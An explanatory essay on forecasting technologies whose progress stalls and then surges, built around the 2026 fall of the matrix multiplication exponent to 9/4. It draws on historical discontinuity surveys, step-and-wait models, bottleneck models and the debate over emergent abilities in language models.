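# Forecasting a fast-changing technology when surges can follow long plateaus

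## What are a plateau and a surge, and how is their size measured?

Technology forecasting means predicting how good a technology will be at a later date. A common method is to choose a number that tracks the technology, such as the price of a battery or the top speed of an aircraft, plot its past values against time and extend the line. Forecasters call the number a metric and the line a trend. Many trends hold for decades. Sometimes, though, a metric barely changes for a generation and then changes more in a day than it did in all that time, and anyone who extended the flat stretch is badly wrong. Forecasters can also easily make the opposite mistake of treating a one-off leap as the new normal rate of progress.

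Progress on the exponent of matrix multiplication is unusually clear to measure, because mathematicians have tracked it by proof since 1969. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ arithmetic steps by the textbook method. The exponent, written ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that any method can approach as the grids grow very large. Doubling n multiplies the work by 2 to the power ω, so the textbook exponent of 3 means eight times the work. The metric is the lowest upper bound anyone has proved for ω, which changes over the years although ω itself is fixed.

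In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied two 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger grid lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, about 2.8074. For two grids of side 1,024, the school method needs about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's about 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the main records that followed. By 1979 the exponent had fallen only to 2.7799. Schönhage then reached 2.522 in 1981, and Coppersmith and Winograd reached 2.3755 in 1990. By 2024, 34 years later, the record had fallen by about 0.004, to 2.371339.

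In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for changes of slope in many records of discovery. It saw "no sign of acceleration" in the matrix multiplication exponent, a fair reading of the data. Within days, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the record by only 0.00016, to 2.371177. The paper used the laser method, the technique behind every improvement of the past 40 years, and enlarged its central optimisation problem from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that rewrites programs to improve them, refined the search.

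That was the last record before October. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal AI model (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*), and one of them lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. Zadeh's paper, dated the same day, lowered the old record to 2.371159. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent cannot be lower than 9/4.

The October proof starts from polynomial multiplication instead of the laser method. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes about 2a − 1 multiplications in the long run, because the product has 2a − 1 coefficients. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) re-proves the result more simply and checks it with Lean, software that verifies proofs. It defines a quantity P(a) that measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from such a polynomial product.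 A construction that packs three smaller polynomial products into one larger product makes P(a) at least a^(4/3). But the extracted matrix multiplication can't require more multiplications than the polynomial product does, so P(a) is at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω). As a grows, both bounds can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4. The paper also applies its key inequality to an object that Strassen published in 1987. That alone gives ω ≤ 2.32112, which is lower than any record between 1990 and August 2026.

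### Plateaus, surges and the shapes they leave

A plateau is a long period in which a metric improves little or not at all, such as 1990 to August 2026 for the exponent. A surge is a short period in which a metric improves far more than its earlier trend implied.

The rate of progress after a surge matters as much as the surge's height. In a level jump, the metric leaps once and then returns to its earlier rate of progress. In a rate change, or trend break, progress continues at a new rate. Suppose a metric has been gaining two units a year and one day leaps from 600 to 800. On that day, a level jump and a rate change look the same. If the metric stands at 820 ten years later, the leap was a level jump, and if it stands at 900, the rate changed as well.

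Rates of progress have changed both with and without a clear jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. For the price of books, the older trend is too ambiguous to tell whether there was a jump. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, had both a jump and a rate change. In 1987 one compound raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as the old trend would have in 140 years, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

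The book figures are doubling times because book production grew by a steady percentage each year. On an ordinary graph, this exponential growth curves upwards ever more steeply, so the latest years always look like a surge. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem because equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. If a metric starts at A and grows by a fraction g each year, its value after t years is A(1 + g)^t. The logarithm of that value is log A + t·log(1 + g), which is a straight line in t with slope log(1 + g). A bend in that line is a rate change and a vertical step is a level jump. Printing caused a rate change, raising growth in book production from about 0.7% a year to about 1.6%.

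The matrix exponent ω doesn't need to be put on a logarithmic scale, because it is already a kind of logarithm. For grids of a given size n, ignoring constant factors, the logarithm of the work is ω times log n. Equal falls in ω therefore cut the work by equal ratios, so it makes sense to measure progress by subtracting the new value of ω from the old one.

Many metrics follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it nears a limit. Its early part is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, and its late part is a plateau. Plateaus are hard to interpret because the technology may have reached its limit, or only the current method may have. When the exponent flattened after 1990, only the laser method had reached its limit. The flattening looked like the top of an S-curve, but considerably lower values were still possible.

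### From a jump to years of progress

The October surge was a fall of 0.121, a number that means little to anyone outside the field and can't be compared with a rise in kelvin or in books. AI Impacts makes jumps comparable by converting them into years of progress at the earlier rate. It divides the size of the jump by that rate, then subtracts the years that passed since the last data point. In its worked example, a metric that has been gaining two units a year stands at 600 and reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed puts the technology 95 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

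If a metric has been growing exponentially, the size of a surge is measured by the ratio of the new value to the old one. For example, if a quantity that doubles every two years suddenly grows 32-fold, it has doubled five times, which is ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

Between 1990 and August 2026 the proved exponent fell from 2.375477 to 2.371177, a drop of 0.0043 in 36 years, or about 0.00012 a year. In October it fell by another 0.121177, to 2.25, which is roughly 1,010 years of progress at the earlier rate. The previous record was only weeks old, so the progress expected since then is too small to be worth subtracting.

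The same jump looks quite different if the baseline starts in 1969. Over the 57 years from then, the exponent fell by 0.436, or about 0.0077 a year, so the October jump equals about 16 years of progress at that rate. The records in Zadeh's list allow other baselines too.

| Baseline period | Fall in the exponent per year | October 2026 jump, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1990 | 0.0206 | 6 |
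| 1969–2026 | 0.0077 | 16 |
| 2021–2026 | 0.00034 | 360 |
| 1990–2026 | 0.00012 | 1,010 |
| 2014–2021 | 0.0000006 | 197,000 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. The last result is absurd because the record hardly moved between 2014 and 2021, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous answer. By this measure, any surge after a perfectly flat plateau would be infinitely large. Even the thousand-year figure is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Ending both long baselines in 2024, at 2.371339, gives 997 years and 15 years. Rounding the 1990 record to 2.3755, as METR does, lowers the 997 to about 990 and leaves the 15 unchanged.

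The size of a surge depends on the baseline, and the right baseline depends on the question. Someone in August 2026 who wanted to forecast the next year's exponent would have extended the recent record, and measured against that forecast the error was about a thousand years. Someone asking whether October's step was unusual for the problem should look at the whole history. Schönhage's step in 1981 lowered the exponent by 0.258, more than twice as much as October's. At the rate of the decade before it, that step was equal to about 94 years of progress, but it took only two.

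The measured size of a surge depends on the shape of the assumed trend as well as its starting date. The SS Great Eastern, a giant civilian ship of the nineteenth century, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. If they were following a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising, AI Impacts puts the ship only 11 or 13 years ahead. AI Impacts used subjective judgement both to choose the shapes of its trends and to decide whether each past trend was clear enough for a jump to stand out from it. A figure for years of progress is therefore not much use without the period and the curve used to calculate it.

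Where a metric has known end points, a simpler measure that needs no baseline is the share of the whole distance that one step covers. The matrix multiplication exponent fell by 0.75 in total, from the textbook 3 to 9/4. Strassen's step in 1969 accounts for 26% of that, Schönhage's for 34% and the October 2026 proof for 16%. The 36 years of work from 1990 to August 2026 account for 0.6%. By this measure the October step was big, but Strassen's and Schönhage's were bigger. These shares could not be calculated before 24 November because the lower end point was not yet known.

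### A surge that ended its own trend

The exponent fell by about 0.016 a year from 1981 to 1990, compared with about 0.003 a year in the 1970s. A forecaster who saw Schönhage's result and expected faster progress would have been right for nearly a decade.

The same forecast failed within seven weeks in 2026. Most researchers had assumed that the lowest possible exponent was 2, since the product of two n-by-n grids has n² entries and writing them down takes n² steps, as Quanta Magazine (2021) explained. One of the field's record-setters told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the point of the work "is to see how close to 2 you can come". In October, the new proof therefore seemed to have covered about a third of the remaining distance to 2, and the rest still seemed possible. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials (2026)* proves that no recombination of the October ingredients can give an exponent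 below 9/4, but it does not rule out doing better with other ingredients.

The November result puts a lower bound of 9/4 on the matrix multiplication exponent. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find repeats. An exponent below 9/4 would supply identities for compressing many such networks into one. Repeating the compression would shrink the network below the minimum size that OpenAI derives for that job, which is a contradiction. OpenAI formalised the lower bound in Lean. If it stands, a September preprint by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, which puts the exponent at 2, cannot be right. October's step would also have covered all the remaining distance, and the metric will never improve again.

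Matrix multiplication still has room to improve on measures other than the exponent. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the October proof into an explicit algorithm but called it "galactic", meaning that its hidden constant factors are enormous. The surge in the exponent has so far not made matrix multiplication faster on real computers. OpenAI's November paper also argues that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions, though its Lean proof does not cover this bound. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the bound is about 3 million, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method. How much of that gap a usable algorithm can close is still unknown.

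## How often have technologies surged after a long slow stretch?

The matrix multiplication exponent can't be used to judge how common surges are, because it became widely known only after it surged. Estimating their frequency requires a sample that also includes technologies where nothing dramatic happened. AI Impacts spent several years, up to 2020, collecting technological trends and looking for jumps in them.

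AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of abrupt change by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden steps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers then looked for a metric that each suggestion might have affected, favouring metrics that had clear data and seemed likely to contain a jump. They skipped metrics where a jump would mean nothing, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. About 50 suggestions never reached a finished analysis. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of finished trends as both 37 and 38, but the full tally has 38, in about 21 areas.

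The researchers scored each new data point by how many years of progress on the past trend it represented, minus the years since the previous data point. They assumed the trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. A technology that stands still for a century and then exactly makes up the lost ground therefore scores zero. The subtraction can greatly reduce the score of a surge that follows a plateau. For example, the record for the tallest freestanding structure had stood at 553 metres for 34 years before 2009. The Burj Khalifa then reached 830 metres, a gain worth about 66 years at the earlier rate, but it scores only 32.

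The survey found 63 events that each advanced a trend by at least ten years of progress at its earlier rate. Ten were "robust", meaning they stood clear of an established trend, and advanced it by more than 100 years. Another five were robust and advanced their trends by 10 to 100 years. The remaining 48 departed from trends that were too short, sparse or noisy for the departure to be remarkable. AI Impacts also gives a figure of 53 "smaller or less robust" events, which is the 48 plus the five, so adding all the published numbers counts five events twice.

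The ten large jumps came from the Pyramid of Djoser, the SS Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor. They occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. On average they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, although a given trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year.

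### Explosives, telegrams and superconductors

Explosives are usually measured by how many kilograms of TNT have the same effect as one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the ninth century and the best explosive of 1942 about 1.85, which is growth of roughly 0.11% a year. The nuclear bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500. At the old rate, that 2,400-fold gain would have taken about 7,000 years, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. If the earlier growth is treated as linear instead of exponential, the figure is 3.8 million years. Progress stayed much faster than before, and by 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as potent as TNT, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

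Nuclear weapons raised explosive power per kilogram by the equivalent of thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but at first they brought little or no progress in power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts puts the cost of making one of the 1946 bombs at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison favors TNT, since its figure covers only the explosive material and not a finished bomb, but it shows no sudden improvement. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, also finds wartime manufacturing costs comparable. It estimates that nuclear bombing became about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950, once the stockpile had passed 100 weapons.

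Whether the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, counts as a surge depends on the choice of metric in much the same way. Ships took over a week to carry a message between New York and London, while the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts scores this as a jump of more than 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, as Grace points out, so someone tracking the delivery time of long reports would have seen no surge. The cable also failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

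Superconductors come closest to the pattern of a plateau, a surge and another plateau. The record temperature for superconductivity stood at about 23 kelvin from 1973 until 1986, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything much above 30. A ceramic reached 35 kelvin in 1986, a related one reached 93 in 1987, and by 1988 the record was around 125. The 1987 step was the jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then stalled again for 27 years.

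Most of the ten big jumps did not follow a standstill like this one. In the survey's underlying data, the previous data point was at most 12 years old in every case except the Pyramid of Djoser, where the gap was 1,350 years. Typically the old technology was still improving slowly when something much better arrived.

Jumps and lasting changes of pace also tended to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern is also partly true by construction, because the first point on a much steeper trend will often lie well above the old trend.

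### How long plateaus last

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies 18 plateaus in 11 records, which range from the fuel efficiency of tractors to the length of bridges. AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. They lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. Periods of progress averaged 20 years, so these technologies spent about as long on a plateau as off one.

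The 53-year plateau is the altitude record for human flight, unbroken from 1970 to the time of writing in 2023. The height record for structures stalled for 46 years from 1963, and the record for bridge spans stalled for 45 years from 1937. At least three of the 18 plateaus, including the one in tractors, had not ended when the data ended. Progress resumed after most of the others, but the list doesn't measure how fast, so it doesn't show what share ended in a surge.

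The record for light intensity stalled for 17 years from 1943. Lasers then raised it by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, after which it stalled for another 19. The earlier survey lists only one jump in light intensity, an argon flash in 1943, which Grace did not judge robust. The survey misses the laser surge because it scores one data point at a time, and the surge was spread over years of successive records. A forecaster in 1959 who expected the stall to continue would have been just as wrong as if the surge had come in a single jump.

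### Correcting for the choice of cases

AI Impacts describes its frequencies as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends because its researchers went looking for jumps. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a fairer estimate by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had no obvious reason to favour abrupt change. Sempere read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the jumps (24% of the sample) seemed "big".

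To compare this with the 32%, Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 big cases would turn out to be large and robust under closer study. That gives four technologies in 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounds to about 10%. An AI Impacts researcher checked the guess against eight of the 50 that the group had already studied. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those seven, all large and robust. Applying that rate to the 12 gives about five in 50, which fits the 10% estimate, though seven cases are very few.

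The same researcher also noted, as a harder problem, that Sempere's entries range from fields as broad as robotics to ones as narrow as condoms, and a broad field has more places for a jump to occur. Sempere sorted the list by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but whether a field had a "big" jump is still one person's judgement after a short read.

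Sempere's estimate of timing is weaker because it uses only technologies whose big jump has already happened. Leaving out printing, they took 88 years on average to jump, counting from 1750 or from their own beginnings if later. This suggests about a 1% chance per year for a technology that will jump at some point, and 0.1% for one picked at random. Including technologies whose jump is still to come would make the average longer.

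### Technologies that move in steps

For a 2005 study of commercial products, marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis compiled performance records from sources such as technical journals, company reports and museums. In a summary of their research, they describe improvement as sporadic, with many periods of no change followed by spurts. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc lamps, then improved enough to retake the lead.

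In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a model called Step And Wait. It treats a technology as flat until the next step, then estimates the length of the wait and the size of the step. They fitted it to 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. The average wait ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to 19.73 years for incandescent light bulbs.

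The median of the 25 waits is about four and a half years, and only four exceed ten. The study counts any improvement as a step, however small, and records only the best product on sale, so some flat stretches are gaps between product launches. Long waits were not generally followed by large steps. The average step for incandescent bulbs, after nearly 20 years, was about 12%. Across the 25 technologies, longer waits went with slightly smaller steps (a correlation of −0.32), although after allowing for age and competition, the study finds that long earlier waits predict larger steps.

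When the team hid the last five years of data and used the step model to forecast them, its typical error was less than half that of exponential and S-shaped curves fitted with the same extra information. More surprisingly, a forecast of no change also beat the step model's other rivals, since many technologies barely change over five years when the waits between steps are this long.

Progress in algorithms, the step-by-step methods that computers follow, is even more uneven. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem. They counted an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time. By that standard, the average family has had 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm. Almost half the families have improved little or not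 at all, while 14% have improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year.

An annual average like that spreads a few leaps over decades. The obvious way to build an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of entries. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut this to the cube of the number, and in the same year Hu and Tucker cut it to barely more than proportional. Nobody has improved on the growth rate of that exact method since. This half-century plateau looks very different from a plateau in an unsolved problem. *Algorithm Improvement*, a keynote talk on the same research, reports that nearly two-thirds of the problems already have algorithms with the best possible growth rate. Many plateaus in this field therefore cannot end in a surge on that metric.

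### The smooth cases, and how common surges are

Many technologies improve without long waits or leaps. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, the capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018 or the energy of particle accelerators. Sherry and Thompson contrast the rare, large improvements in algorithms with the smooth progress of computer hardware. The costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen at fairly steady percentage rates for decades, and Farmer and Lafond's forecasting study uses many series of this kind. But these series have their own selection problem, because a long cost record exists only if people kept making and buying the product.

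Some of the smoothness also comes from measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. A metric that doubles every two years has to jump by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, to get a century ahead. Explosives before 1945 were improving so slowly that a 12% gain would have put them a century ahead. Fast-moving fields can therefore hardly ever produce a "large" jump by this definition, even when a tenfold jump would transform an industry.

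How often jumps occur also depends on the kind of metric. Grace reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a jump of a century or more. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are plenty of small ones to find. If that is right, cost and overall performance should surge less often than eye-catching records do.

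| Sample | What counts as a surge | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 38 trends chosen for likely jumps | At least 10 years of progress at once | 53% |
| The same 38 trends | At least 100 years at once | 39% |
| The same 38 trends | At least 100 years, clear of an established trend | 32% |
| Sempere, 50 technologies from a general list | "Big" in Sempere's judgement | 24% |
| The same 50 technologies | Estimated to be large and robust | 8% |
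| Sherry and Thompson, algorithm families | Average improvement above 1,000% a year | 14% |

The best guess is that about one in ten ordinary technologies has had a leap worth a century of its earlier progress, and perhaps one in four has had something its historians would call a big jump. At 0.1% a year, any one trend has about a 1% chance of a century-sized leap in a decade. That rate probably understates the modern risk, because it is an average over many centuries with few or no jumps, and most of the jumps came after 1800. However, Grace sees no obvious rise in their frequency since then, and seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900 had happened by 1960.

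Someone forecasting a technology that has plateaued needs to know what share of plateaus end in a surge, and none of these figures quite measures that. Finding that share would require listing plateaus without knowing how they ended and following each one forward, which none of these studies did.

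## Why can a long plateau end in a surge?

Nobody has measured what share of plateaus end in a surge, so a forecaster looking at a plateau has to ask what is causing it. The economic historian Alexander Field points out in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (1994) that this pattern does not show up in national figures. Technology's contribution to overall growth is fairly stable, but a single industry's methods can stay much the same for decades or even centuries before a breakthrough, which sometimes comes without much warning. Whether there is any warning depends largely on the mechanism behind the surge.

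### A new method overtakes an old one

As a method nears its limit, each further gain gets harder. Meanwhile a newer method may be improving quickly from a much lower level. A record shows only the best performance so far, so the newer method doesn't affect it until it overtakes the old one. Suppose the old method is stuck at 100 and the newer one starts at 10 and improves by 25% a year. The record stays flat for about ten years, then rises by 25% a year and reaches about 870 by year 20, even though the newer method's growth rate never changed.

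According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the aircraft speed record rose through three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its own limit. Propellers gave way to turbojets, and the last generation, ramjets, stopped at about 3,500 km/h. That record still stands because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor, so a new technology doesn't always follow when an old one reaches its limit. Someone also has to keep funding the new technology during the years when it is worse than the old one.

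A plateau can also end when a new method beats the established one in its first published result. The polynomial method did this in October 2026, when it lowered the matrix multiplication exponent without any public history of slowly catching up with the laser method.

### One part holds back the rest

A technology's total cost can also plateau while people are improving most of its parts, if the part they haven't improved makes up most of the total. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which a technology's cost is the sum of the costs of its parts. The parts depend on one another, so changing one also changes the costs of others. Engineers record these links in a design structure matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every part. A published matrix for a car's brake system has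 13 parts.

Innovation in the model is blind trial and error:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the cluster of parts that a change to it would affect, including the part itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them all.

Suppose a technology has a single part with cost c, measured as a fraction of the highest possible cost. Each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random, with all costs up to that maximum equally likely. The chance that the new cost is lower is then c, and a lower cost averages c/2. Each success therefore halves the cost on average, and halving the cost doubles the expected wait for the next success. After t attempts the cost is about 1/t, so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

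Larger clusters are much harder to improve, because one expensive draw can outweigh the savings from several cheap ones. Suppose every part in a cluster already costs a tenth of its ceiling. Under the model's formula, a random redraw lowers the cluster's total cost 1 time in 10 if the cluster has one part, 1 time in 50 if it has two, and about 1 time in 940 if it has four. When every cluster has d parts, the cost after many attempts falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. If γd is 3, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure for real industries.

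Real designs have clusters of different sizes. A part can improve through any cluster it belongs to, but in the long run it improves fastest through the smallest one. The part whose smallest cluster is the largest therefore improves most slowly, and this bottleneck sets the long-run pace of the whole technology. If γ is 1 and the bottleneck's smallest cluster has two parts, halving the total cost takes four times as many attempts as the technology has had so far, or 16 times as many if that cluster has four parts.

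The number of bottlenecks determines whether progress looks smooth. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs of seven parts 50,000 times each. In one design, four parts tied as the slowest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily because their separate jumps averaged out. In another, a single part improved much more slowly than the rest and gradually came to make up most of the cost. The total then barely moved until a rare improvement to that part brought it down sharply. Each run of this design gave a different pattern of plateaus and drops, so two identical technologies could have different histories through luck alone.

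After a big drop in the bottleneck, the next-slowest part briefly matters most, and the total falls at that part's faster pace until the old bottleneck dominates again. In this model, a breakthrough therefore brings a jump in level followed by a temporarily faster pace. That may be one reason jumps and changes of pace so often coincided in Grace's survey.

In the model, inventors learn nothing from earlier attempts, whereas real engineers who know which part is the bottleneck will work on it. The links between parts also never change, although engineers often make progress by redesigning them. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing design grids with cost histories, but did not run the test. They also warned that γ is hard to measure separately, and that a coarse grid and a detailed grid of the same product will give different results.

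### Small gains that cross a threshold

Some tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If such a task has ten steps and each independently succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰).

| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a ten-step task, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 percentage points to the success rate on the whole task, but raising it from 80% to 99% adds almost 80. Someone who tracks only whole-task success sees a plateau and then a surge, even if per-step success has been rising steadily for years.

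The most closely studied example is the language model, an AI system that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers improve these models largely by scaling them up, which means adding training text, computation and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The error in predicting text, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably with scale, but scores on particular tasks often don't improve in the same way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%.

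This looks less dramatic if each sum is treated as a three-step task. If every answer had three digits and the model's errors were independent, the success rates per digit would be the cube roots of those scores, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The per-digit rate would then have risen by about 19 points per doubling of model size at first and about 13 points per doubling later, so its growth would have slowed slightly while the score for whole sums jumped from 8% to 80%.

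### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s researchers disagreed about whether sudden leaps in AI models' abilities were real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores. The paper listed dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems over several tenfold increases in training computation, then improved sharply when training used about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA did the same at about 10²³.

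One example is a plateau that experts misread. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two different contexts, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance with broadly the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much computation.

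In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden leaps came from the scoring. Their explanation is the ten-step calculation with tokens (words or fragments of words) in place of steps. If the chance p of getting one token right rises smoothly with scale, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L, which stays near zero and then rises sharply. They tested this on four GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved gradually with scale.

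Small tests make the effect stronger. A model that gets 0.1% of questions right will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, but did not claim that language models can never have them.

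Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and judged it incomplete. Loss did improve in small models while their accuracy was still at chance, but that didn't explain why accuracy rose sharply when it did. Partial credit also has problems. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

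Later experiments found thresholds that smoother scoring didn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models during training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. It reports that accuracy, the probability of the right answer and a squared-error score all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, with six other researchers, qualified their earlier result in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They found that a smooth score is not always a predictable one. On one science exam, the raw log-probability of the right answer followed training computation closely for about 90% of questions. When they considered only the probabilities of the answers on offer, the share fell to 40%, because the score then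 also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer.

Those who see sudden leaps and those who see gradual progress may both have been partly right. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that, at each size, differed only in their random starting points. On long additions, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the method and one that hadn't, with few in between. The two groups remained when the team switched to continuous scores, so the leap was real for any single model. But the share of models in the successful group grew gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they see a series of failures and then a success, which looks like a sharp threshold.

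Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when its performance leaps. They focused on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Several heads learned which words to look at in the same interval. When the researchers gave the earlier copy the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later one, it recovered most of the missing performance. A few components had been limiting a model that was otherwise nearly ready, so this threshold was also a bottleneck.

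Sudden gains on single tasks tend to average out in broad measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general capabilities rarely jump, and that on most tasks with reported emergence the gain is at most 50 percentage points. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of thousands of public models that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

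The dispute matters less to forecasters than it might seem, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A nearly correct sum is of little use to someone who needs the correct one, so a model's usefulness can surge even if its underlying skill improves smoothly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about practical and policy decisions.

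The threshold explanation doesn't guarantee a surge, since steady improvement on each step may stop before the whole task becomes feasible. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), a study of knowledge-dependent tasks, suggests that some abilities may never appear in a given type of model, however large it gets. We therefore can't tell from a flat score whether a task is almost within reach or out of reach.

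### Inputs that wait for a missing piece

Computing power, data and known methods can pile up for years with little effect because one ingredient is missing. When that ingredient arrives, people can use the whole stock at once, and progress can surge. This unused stock is called an overhang.

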